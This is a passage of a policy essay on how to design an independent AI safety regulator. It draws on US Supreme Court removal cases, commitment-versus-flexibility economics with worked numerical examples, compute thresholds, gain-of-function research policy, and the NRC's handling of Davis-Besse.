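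On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud from before her appointment. It was the first time a president had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The Court rejected the government's claims that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about an official's conduct would count as cause, and that judges could not reinstate a governor during a lawsuit. Accepting any one of these claims would have left governors with almost no legal protection against dismissal.

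The majority based the Federal Reserve's exemption on history. Congress gave the national banks of 1791 and 1816 similar independence from the president, so the modern central bank continues a tradition that goes back to the founders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. This is a good question because the economic argument for independence depends on whether a decision-maker faces a temptation, not on whether Congress created a similar body in the eighteenth century.

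Cook's victory was also narrow. The justices held that she was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to reply, and that cause must meet "a substantial threshold", but they did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify dismissal. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president can still dismiss a governor if he establishes the grounds more carefully.

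Trump soon tried again to remove Cook. A memorandum of 7 October provided for a closed hearing of at most four hours before a White House committee, which would report to him on whether there was cause for removal, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026). The administration later set the hearing for 14 December, and Cook's lawyer replied that she would not attend without major changes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*. A four-hour hearing is a small burden for a president who wants to free a seat on the board. However, the courts still have to accept the reason for removal, and the litigation had already kept Cook in office for more than a year, whereas Turkey's president replaced his central bank governor overnight.

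### What this leaves for an AI safety agency

An American AI agency that licensed models or issued stop orders would almost certainly exercise executive power over private companies. Congress could still give its leaders fourteen-year terms, as Lumiere proposes, but the president could probably dismiss them at any time. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would not easily solve this, because the Supreme Court warned in a footnote to Cook's case that its ruling did not cover new regulatory powers with only a remote connection to monetary policy.

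The agency's powers would probably survive the loss of its independence. When the Supreme Court has found a protection for an agency's independence unconstitutional, it has usually struck down that protection and left the rest of the law in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, worried that presidents now control agencies that Congress might never have given so much power if it had foreseen this. If Congress wanted to take that power back, it would probably need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. An AI agency designed to restrain developers could therefore let a president license the companies he favours and stop the others.

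Congress has other ways to make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including requiring Senate approval of the agency's leaders, a quorum for any decision, and a supermajority vote. It warns that these could prevent an agency from acting quickly or at all. The effect on AI safety depends on what happens when the agency does nothing.

Suppose a seven-member commission needs five votes to act. If companies may release models unless the commission stops them, a president can prevent every stop order by dismissing three members. If companies instead need a licence to release a model, the same dismissals block all releases until the president gets at least one replacement through the Senate. A licence requirement therefore protects the public when the commission cannot act, though it is costly for developers. The remaining commissioners may still vote for a licence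 to keep their jobs, so this design makes an override harder but does not restore the protection that the Court removed.

Congress could also separate investigation from enforcement. The Supreme Court has left open whether the president must control bodies that only investigate and provide information. If the leaders of such bodies can still be protected from removal by the president, Congress could create a protected inspectorate to test models and publish its findings, while a different agency issues orders. A president could ignore the findings but would find it harder to hide them, so an override would at least be public. However, inspectors who could compel companies to hand over documents might not qualify for that protection.

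These limits come from the US Constitution, and other countries can protect their regulators more firmly. But most frontier developers are American, and a British or European regulator can directly regulate only what they do in its own market.

### An override or a correction

A democracy has to be able to change bad rules, so a rule's survival isn't always a success. If tests showed that a licensing threshold was blocking harmless medical models, a legislature would be right to raise it. A government defeats a rule's purpose when it overrides the rule to escape the burden the rule was meant to impose.

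*Inflation targets and central bank independence* (John Q, 2011) describes a weak form of independence, in which the government does not direct the bank's decisions. John Q thinks a higher inflation target would reduce the bank's independence, and he welcomes that. Elected politicians who announce a new target for future years are choosing a goal, whereas ordering a rate cut before an election, or dismissing a governor to get one, means making the decision they had delegated. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Trump v. Cook* when it asked whether the stated cause shows that an official is unfit or only serves to install a "more congenial" one.

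A change to an AI rule looks more like a correction if it applies to every developer, takes effect after a delay, and responds to evidence that outsiders can check. A waiver for one company's finished model looks like an override, even if the legislature votes for it. Delay is probably the most useful of these tests, because a government that only wants to get one model released gains little from a rule change that starts a year later. But a delay would also hold up urgent fixes, so a law might let the government tighten a safety rule at once but make it wait before loosening one.

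Some real cases remain hard to classify. Germany's amendment followed the constitution, and the danger it addressed was serious. But the election on 23 February had given two parties at the edges of the political spectrum enough seats to block an amendment together, so the sponsors passed theirs through the outgoing parliament in its last days. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned as a defender of the debt brake, so voters who believed him can reasonably call the amendment a broken promise, even if its supporters can reasonably call it a correction.

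### The case for elected control

Many people would object to an independent AI regulator even if its independence worked perfectly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Slaughter* that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If an independent commission blocked a model that could have sped up drug research, patients could not vote out the people responsible. Roberts added that officials protected from the president often become more dependent on Congress, so a law that ends political pressure from the president can increase it from Congress.

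Expertise does not settle the matter either. Gorsuch observed that even experts' policy decisions nearly always involve a choice between competing values. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is worth taking for faster medical research. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, was hardly a neutral expert, since by Gorsuch's account he owed his seat on the FTC mainly to party loyalty.

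Insulating a regulator from political control can also provoke the political attacks it is meant to prevent. President Andrew Jackson hated the Second Bank of the United States partly because he could not control it. In 1832 he vetoed the renewal of its charter, and then easily won re-election. The country had no central bank for almost eighty years and suffered repeated financial panics in that time. An AI regulator that the public saw as unaccountable might also be abolished, which would remove more protection than an occasional override would.

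Defenders of independence reply that a legislature can choose independence democratically. Kovner, of the Richmond Fed, recalls that in 1935 the head of the Federal Reserve himself wanted the president to control monetary policy, and that Congress kept the Fed independent after hearing the arguments. This is a good reply as long as a later Congress can reverse the choice. It is weaker the more entrenched the rule is, because voters who never agreed to the rule then need a supermajority to change it.

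The executives who now decide whether to release a frontier model answer to boards and investors, and voters cannot remove them. Moving the decision to a regulator whom the president can dismiss would make it more accountable to voters, though it would do less to solve the problem of temptation. If the legislature sets the acceptable level of risk and can revise it at fixed intervals, the regulator needs protection only when applying that level to a particular model, which is when the pressure on her is greatest.

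## How rigid a rule can be when the technology keeps changing

A rule that is hard to change blocks good revisions as well as bad ones, so the right amount of rigidity depends on how often the rule is wrong. In AI, that amount can change within a year of the rule's adoption.

### When a rigid rule beats discretion

Suppose a law tells developers to stop when a model crosses a capability threshold. (The figures are invented.) Crossing it signals a real danger with probability p and is otherwise a false alarm. Stopping is worth 10 if the danger is real and costs 3 if it is not, because people go without a useful model. A developer left to decide for itself stops in 40% of the real cases, explains away the evidence in the rest, and never stops for a false alarm. On average, the two arrangements are worth:

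Rigid rule = 10p − 3(1 − p) = 13p − 3

Discretion = 0.4 × 10p = 4p

The rule does better than discretion only if 13p − 3 is greater than 4p, which means p must be above one third. At p = 0.3, the rule yields 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 and discretion yields 1.2, because seven in ten alarms are false and stopping for all of them loses more than the developer's lapses do.

Now let an outside body waive the rule case by case. It waives 80% of the false alarms and, through error or pressure, 10% of the real ones, so it stops 90% of the real dangers and 20% of the harmless models:

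Outside body = 0.9 × 10p − 0.2 × 3(1 − p) = 9.6p − 0.6

At p = 0.3 this comes to 2.7 − 0.42 = 2.28, nearly twice what discretion achieves.

| Chance that an alarm is real | Rigid rule | Discretion | Outside body with waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 3.2 | 7.08 |

The outside body does best when p is between about 11% and 71%. Above that range, nearly every alarm is real, so a power to waive the rule mostly lets dangers through.

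The ranking also depends on the other numbers. If the developer stopped in 70% of the real cases instead of 40%, the rigid rule would beat the developer's discretion only if p were above 50%. If the danger were ten times as bad, so that stopping it was worth 100, the rigid rule would beat discretion once p passed 5%, and would beat the outside body once p passed 19%, because each mistaken waiver would do much more harm. At the original stakes and p = 30%, an outside body that waived more than 46% of the real dangers would do worse than the developer left alone.

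Nobody has measured p for an AI threshold, and developers and their critics would also dispute the 10 and the 3. But the example shows what they should argue about. Someone who wants a rigid rule for catastrophic risks can concede that most alarms will be false, while advocates of waivers have to explain why the body granting them would get most of the real cases right.

### Floors and exits

Economists have studied the same trade-off in personal saving. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who knows she will be tempted to overspend but will also learn more about her needs before she spends. If an outsider could verify those needs, a contract could specify how much to spend in each case, and the trade-off would disappear. If only she knows them, any freedom she keeps to meet real needs also lets her overspend.

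Their main result is that the best rule can be just a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it. This holds if and only if the distribution of needs meets a technical condition, roughly that greater needs do not become rarer too steeply. Nearly all distributions meet it when temptation is weak. Suppose, for example, that nobody ever needs to spend more than 100 and that temptation makes people want a quarter more than they need. A request for 90 may reflect an honest need of 90 or a tempted need of 72, so refusing it could do harm. A request for 110 exceeds anything that anyone could need, so there is no reason to allow it. Amador and colleagues show that the spending limit should be somewhat lower than the greatest possible need, and that it should tighten as temptation grows.

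For AI, the equivalent is a set of minimum safeguards, such as basic security for model weights, that every developer must meet and may exceed. The minimum should be low enough that no honest finding could justify doing less. Setting it is difficult because drafters would need to know the full range of possible needs in advance, and that range changes as a new technology develops.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement sometimes makes the person throw money away in order to spend more. The penalty a government faces for overriding its central banker in Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model works in a similar way. In the earlier inflation example, if people still expect inflation of 0.5, overriding the conservative banker would reduce the public's loss by 0.17 in a calm year, by 0.81 after a bad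 shock of 3 points and by 4.2 after one of 10 points. If the penalty is 2, the government has reason to override her only after the 10-point shock. The penalty keeps the government from giving in to everyday temptation but still lets it respond to emergencies, and nobody has to list the emergencies beforehand.

In a later article, Lohmann argued that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from an audience. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others pass because no one cares enough to complain. Using a power to waive an AI rule therefore carries a penalty only if the public learns of each waiver.

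Exits that carry a penalty can also backfire. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) studied governments that promised a fixed exchange rate but could devalue if they accepted a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Unemployment then rises unless the government devalues, which may make devaluing worth the penalty. The expectation can thus cause the devaluation, and Obstfeld found that the result may be far worse than a fixed rate with no exit. Similarly, developers who expect a waiver could sign customers and build data centres before they have one, and refusing it would then hurt a great many people. An authority could protect itself by announcing that it will disregard any costs a developer took on before its model was approved.

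Another way to limit exceptions to a rule is to verify that they are needed. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a rule that lets a decision-maker act freely up to a limit and exceed it only after an audit reveals what the situation requires. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best possible rule. It also constrains decision-makers who never request an audit, because they can't exceed the limit by exaggerating their needs. Trade agreements already work this way. Governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must prove that their circumstances justify exceeding it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*). This design is difficult to apply to AI because Halac and Yared assume perfect audits, whereas tests of AI models often cannot establish whether a danger is real.

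These results assume that the rule will be obeyed. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, examine what happens when penalties have a ceiling and also hurt the society that imposes them. Under a condition on how likely large shocks are, they find that the best rule is still a simple limit, with the maximum penalty for any breach, however small. But the limit should be looser than it would be under perfect enforcement. If penalties are weak and extreme circumstances are rare, the best limit can be one that the government sometimes breaks and is punished for breaking. Stronger penalties justify a tighter limit. The model fits a stop order better than a fine, because a stop order also hurts the public by depriving it of a product, while a fine only moves money. The model implies that a legislature should consider what it can do to a company that ignores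 a threshold before copying the strictest one it can find.

### Numbers that go out of date

The first AI laws relied heavily on one number, the computing power used to train a model. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss the two best-known thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government if they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which was more than anyone had used at that time. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵, roughly the level of the most powerful models then available. Anderljung and Korinek warn that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the risk. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had been growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, training runs become ten times larger in about 19 months.

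By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold. The threshold was meant to pick out a few exceptional systems, but it had come to cover much of the industry. In the example, this corresponds to a fall in p, the share of alarms that are real. If p drops from 50% to 10%, the value of the same rigid rule falls from 3.5 to −1.7.

The same threshold can also miss capable models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch later estimated that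 OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The harm an outdated threshold does depends on what it triggers. Biden's order only required reports, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had to do some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on release at the same threshold would have wrongly blocked every harmless model above it, at much greater expense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had revised the threshold.

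One advantage of numerical thresholds is that a developer knows before training starts whether the rule will apply, and outsiders can estimate the answer from the hardware and how long it ran. A broad standard, such as a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk, is less predictable but stays current, because an authority can apply it to systems that the drafters never imagined. But every case becomes an argument in which the developer holds most of the evidence, and the authority can relax the standard through its interpretations without a vote. A standard therefore needs a default for cases where the evidence is unclear. Anderljung and Korinek would have developers of the riskiest systems show that their models are safe enough, and think it inappropriate to block only those that a regulator has proved unsafe.

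Legislators can also keep the threshold and schedule its revision. Fixing the date in advance keeps anyone from choosing it to suit a model awaiting release. But the reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the threshold will be out of date by a factor of about four after one year and 74 after three. Someone must also have the power to act on each review. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while in California a state agency will recommend changes each year and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

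A training-compute threshold is probably best used to determine which models developers must submit for testing. The authority can then decide whether to stop a model by applying a standard to the test results. This keeps the predictable, easy-to-apply part of the rule rigid and lets the authority use judgement once it has evidence from the tests.

### Twelve years of rules on virus experiments

US policy on risky virus research has used lists, standards, exemptions and reviews in turn. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term entered public debate in 2011, when two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work in 2012 and 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

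In October 2014, after officials discovered safety breaches at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It exempted most tests on naturally occurring viruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* states that the head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The government only encouraged laboratories with other funding to pause such work too.

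The White House kept the power to decide when and how to end the pause. Scientific American reported in 2014 that the White House's advisers expected to finish their work within a year, but NIH (2017) did not announce the end until 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the New York Times that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had granted exceptions for ten of them.

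The count of ten waivers in 21 cases does not show whether the exceptions were good ones, although it sounds lenient. The outside body in the example, which waives 80% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, would waive ten of 21 cases if a little under half of the alarms were real. An official who decided by coin toss would waive about as many. To tell the two apart, someone would have to review the decisions and publish the findings.

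After 2017, a group in the US health department reviewed proposals to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Its advice did not bind the funding agency, which made the decision and also chose which projects to refer. US policies after 2011 defined the research narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The group reviewed only a handful of projects in its first four years, and it had no authority over privately funded laboratories.

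The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The suspension remained in force in the meantime, which favoured caution. Scheduled reviews in AI law could easily slip in the same way, so it matters which rules apply until a review is finished.

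The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as helping an organism to resist treatment, if it could also cause significant harm to society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still be funded after review. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on the possible consequences of the work. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of uncertain projects, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list could cover everything biologists will try. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so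 broad that stopping research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Both have a point, because a rule broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers also restricts useful research.

The effect of a standard this broad depends on who interprets it. The scientist applying for a grant first judges her own project, and her institution certifies that judgement. A new review body may audit up to a quarter of the applications in which the scientist declared that the rules did not apply. The policy describes this body as an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. The policy binds grant recipients, who can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to report dangerous results, but it binds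 the agencies much less. It does not prohibit private research, because that would take further legislation. A similar policy for AI would not cover most frontier developers, because they do not depend on research grants.

### Who may waive a rule, and who may change it

In 2014, the official who could grant an exception ran the agency that was paying for the research. The 2026 policy involves more people but has a similar weakness. An agency head can request a faster review of work critical to national security after consulting the president's science and national security advisers, who may want the results even more than the agency head does. For AI, the equivalent would be letting a ministry of defence or industry exempt the models it hopes to use.

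A waiver applies to one model and depends mainly on technical evidence, so a specialist body outside both the company and the ministries is the natural choice to decide on it. Obstfeld's analysis suggests that the body's members need a personal stake in refusing. He found that harm to society as a whole is not enough to make policymakers use an exit only when they should, so they must also stand to lose something personally. Officials who had to sign and publish their reasons for each waiver would take on a small personal risk, since others could later hold them to account for a bad one.

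Only the legislature can change the rule, but enough waivers on the same grounds amount to a change. A law could send the rule back to the legislature once the body that grants waivers has issued, say, three for the same reason. If the rule is wrong, the legislature can then correct it for every developer instead of leaving the best-connected ones to obtain exceptions.

Many safety advocates would also make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten, for two good reasons. A catastrophe cannot be undone, whereas a delayed product can be released later, and most of the pressure on a regulator comes from people who want a release. If those were the only considerations, it would be sensible to require a simple majority to tighten a rule and a two-thirds majority to loosen it.

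Mistakes then accumulate on the side of too much restriction. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a frightening but misleading incident leads to a bad restriction. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such restriction is 65%, and a minority of just over a third could keep it in force indefinitely. Legislators who foresee this may refuse to tighten the rule even when they should, because they could not reverse the decision. Karnofsky's complaint that people satisfy the letter of an unreasonable commitment and ignore its purpose would also apply to bad restrictions that stay in force.

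It is also not always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Replacing a compute threshold with a test of dangerous abilities would exempt some large models and cover some small ones. Rival developers could disagree about whether that was a tightening or a loosening, and a court would have to decide which vote the change needed. A tighter rule is not always safer either, since stopping useful research or blocking a defensive model also carries risks.

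A legislature could let the authority tighten a rule immediately but have the change expire after a year unless an ordinary majority confirms it. Loosening the permanent rule would still require a larger majority. The authority could then respond quickly to a new danger without making every emergency restriction permanent, but companies that opposed a restriction could end it by delaying the vote until the year ran out.

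## What nuclear and aviation regulators show

A safety authority must be able to refuse permission even when refusing is expensive. American nuclear and aviation regulators have had the legal power to do this for decades, and investigators have documented in unusual detail how they used it. Each regulator missed a serious danger, and the aviation regulator then grounded a valuable aircraft model for 20 months.

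### Separating promotion from safety

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. Critics argued that an agency could not judge reactors impartially while it was trying to get more of them built. Congress agreed, and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

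No AI developer faces oversight comparable to that of commercial nuclear reactors in the United States. Running a reactor requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend or revoke it. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the NRC as having about 2,900 employees, 104 licensed reactors to oversee, and inspectors based at every operating plant.

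Yet in 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down. It gave that order in 1987 to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after discovering control-room staff asleep on duty. Owners may nearly always shut down before the NRC has to order it, or the NRC may be reluctant to give the order. We can't tell which from the count alone. The Davis-Besse case is more informative, because the NRC drafted a shutdown order and then dropped it.

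### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. A steel lid six inches thick covers the vessel that holds its fuel, and 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to guide the control rods. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles of the same kind. If a crack went all the way around, the nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. Without enough water, the fuel can melt.

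In August the NRC wrote to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this general type. Twelve of the reactors had known cracks or were at high risk of them. The NRC wanted the nozzles on those twelve inspected by 31 December, which required shutting the reactors down, unless the owner could justify a delay. The owners of ten complied or agreed to, and an eleventh reactor got 19 extra days because it had already been shut down for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. Davis-Besse's manufacturer had built six other reactors, and all six had cracks.

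*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, describes what followed. Staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and on 21 November its top manager sent the draft to the commissioners. Six days later, a senior NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company about the order and asked him what he could offer to avoid it. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and take several other precautions.

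About a dozen staff met on 28 November and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would fail, or some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order the next day. The draft order had relied on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe. The second vote was a much easier test for the company to pass, because an accident within a few weeks is unlikely even at a badly run plant.

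The February inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles, none of them an immediate danger. In March, during repairs, workers discovered a hole in the lid the size of a pineapple. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked and eaten through the full six inches of structural steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge. GAO concluded that if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not restart until March 2004.

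The inspector general made five findings:

1. The NRC allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.
2. Staff had chosen 31 December because it was practical, and could not defend it when the commissioners' aides asked why a date in early January would be worse.
3. Staff informally demanded absolute proof of a safety problem, although the regulations let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe.
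4. The official who would have signed the order said he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. Every office that reviewed it had approved it, and nobody else raised that doubt.
5. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer without fully understanding it or recording its reasons. It first set out its reasons in writing a year later.

The commissioners rejected most of this. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, called four of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (Meserve, 2003). He pointed out that the NRC's letter had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that staff had correctly predicted the size and type of the cracks. The staff did not know about the corrosion, so he thought it unfair to judge their decision by it. He accepted only that the staff should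 have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

Meserve is right about hindsight. The corrosion had probably taken years, so an inspection in December would have found the hole sooner but not prevented it. His defence of the decision itself is weaker. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of letting the plant run, and that even its low estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. The NRC also told the commissioners' aides that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles. The NRC predicted the cracks correctly, but that does not show it had good grounds for ignoring its own limits.

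### Why a strong legal power went unused

Although the law did not require it, NRC officials came to demand proof that Davis-Besse had a leak, partly because they feared losing in court. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the only way to prove a leak was to shut the reactor down and look. One senior official told the inspector general that the agency was reluctant to act when a case was "gray", which is close to the grey zone that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The difficulty of acting on unclear evidence remained even though a regulator made the decision and a rule put the burden of proof on the company.

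The NRC also had no need to fear a lawsuit. FirstEnergy's nuclear president had told it that he would shut the plant before 31 December if the agency's technical staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. A regulator that overestimates a company's resistance may give up more than it needs to.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant already had a licence, so it would keep running unless the NRC acted. A licence requirement protects the public from an inactive regulator only before a product enters service. An AI model that passed its tests and later turned out to be dangerous would likewise stay in use unless a regulator acted. If its licence expired at short intervals unless the developer produced fresh evidence, the default would again be to keep the model out of service, though customers would be less sure of keeping a product they rely on.

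An AI threshold could be disputed in the same way as the date. Nobody can show that a model trained with slightly more computing power than the limit is dangerous while one trained with slightly less is safe. If officials have to prove this each time, they will lose. A statute can remove the need for that proof by stating that the limit is binding even though its exact position was chosen for convenience.

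NRC inspectors also missed several years of warnings. They saw rust and acid deposits on the lid and knew that acid was clogging air filters, but did not realise what this meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the company less. The agency had closed its office for analysing operating experience in 1999, and in 2000 it dropped an inspection procedure for acid corrosion that staff had rarely found time to use. France, by contrast, had responded to nozzle cracks by requiring extensive inspections at every refuelling.

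In its reply to GAO, the NRC stressed that it must rely heavily on owners for complete and accurate information, which FirstEnergy had not supplied. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28m to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and past inspections.

Even so, the NRC was harder to sway than FirstEnergy's executives, and the plant shut down sooner than it would have if the company had decided alone. FirstEnergy wanted to run it for 89 days past the deadline and ran it for 47. Cutting 42 days of operation is a small gain for a regulator with so much legal power.

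### The case against the NRC, and its new orders

Critics in government now accuse the NRC of excessive caution. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that owners later completed. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames this decline on the NRC, which it says guards against remote risks while ignoring the harm from doing without nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels. It adds that the NRC gains from long reviews because it charges applicants by the hour.

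Those figures cannot show how much of the decline the NRC caused. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, gas became cheap, and reactors became very expensive to build. The two new reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and far over budget, even though the NRC had licensed them in 2012. The underlying complaint is still serious, because a regulator has reason to be too cautious when the public blames it for an accident but seldom for a reactor that nobody built. Congress had already told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

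Trump's order goes further and makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, which partly reverses the separation of 1974. The NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing reactor's operation within a year, and the order caps the fees the agency may collect for each review. The cap removes the incentive to prolong a review, but it also makes the NRC pay for the extra work when an application proves unexpectedly difficult. That matters because fees supplied about 87% of the agency's budget in 2004.

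In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the NRC's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that he was the first commissioner dismissed in the agency's history. That summer Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, other commissioners can expect little protection from the courts. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy but says that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026).

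The NRC rewrote several of its rules in 2026:

- In March it approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for new kinds of reactor that relies more on calculated risk. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final version dropped a requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and refers developers to the NRC's general radiation rules instead.
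- In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactors demonstrated under the Energy and Defense Departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes this as the first major change to the reactor rules under Trump's order.
- In November it published time limits for hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence. Most reactor cases will have 18 or 12 months, and the simplest six, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings will no longer wait for the NRC's experts to finish their review, so opponents may have to argue their case before they know its results.

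In September the NRC also proposed a wider overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, Law360 reported in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

Each of these rules is defensible on its own. Only two plants won approval under the old licensing framework after 1989, and its supporters have to explain why. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites that figure from the American Action Forum, a think tank. The NRC also made some concessions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that it abandoned plans to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue the merits before it had agreed to hear them. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC denies that the data rule lets it skip an independent review, and it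 added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same.

The loss of staff is more worrying, because independent review needs people who can do it. More than 400 staff have left since Trump took office, and ProPublica found the losses especially heavy among reactor safety teams and veterans of ten years or more. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC was meeting its deadlines because it was handling applications more or less one at a time, and that handling several at once would be much harder (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the agency was changing how it worked as well as trying to work faster.

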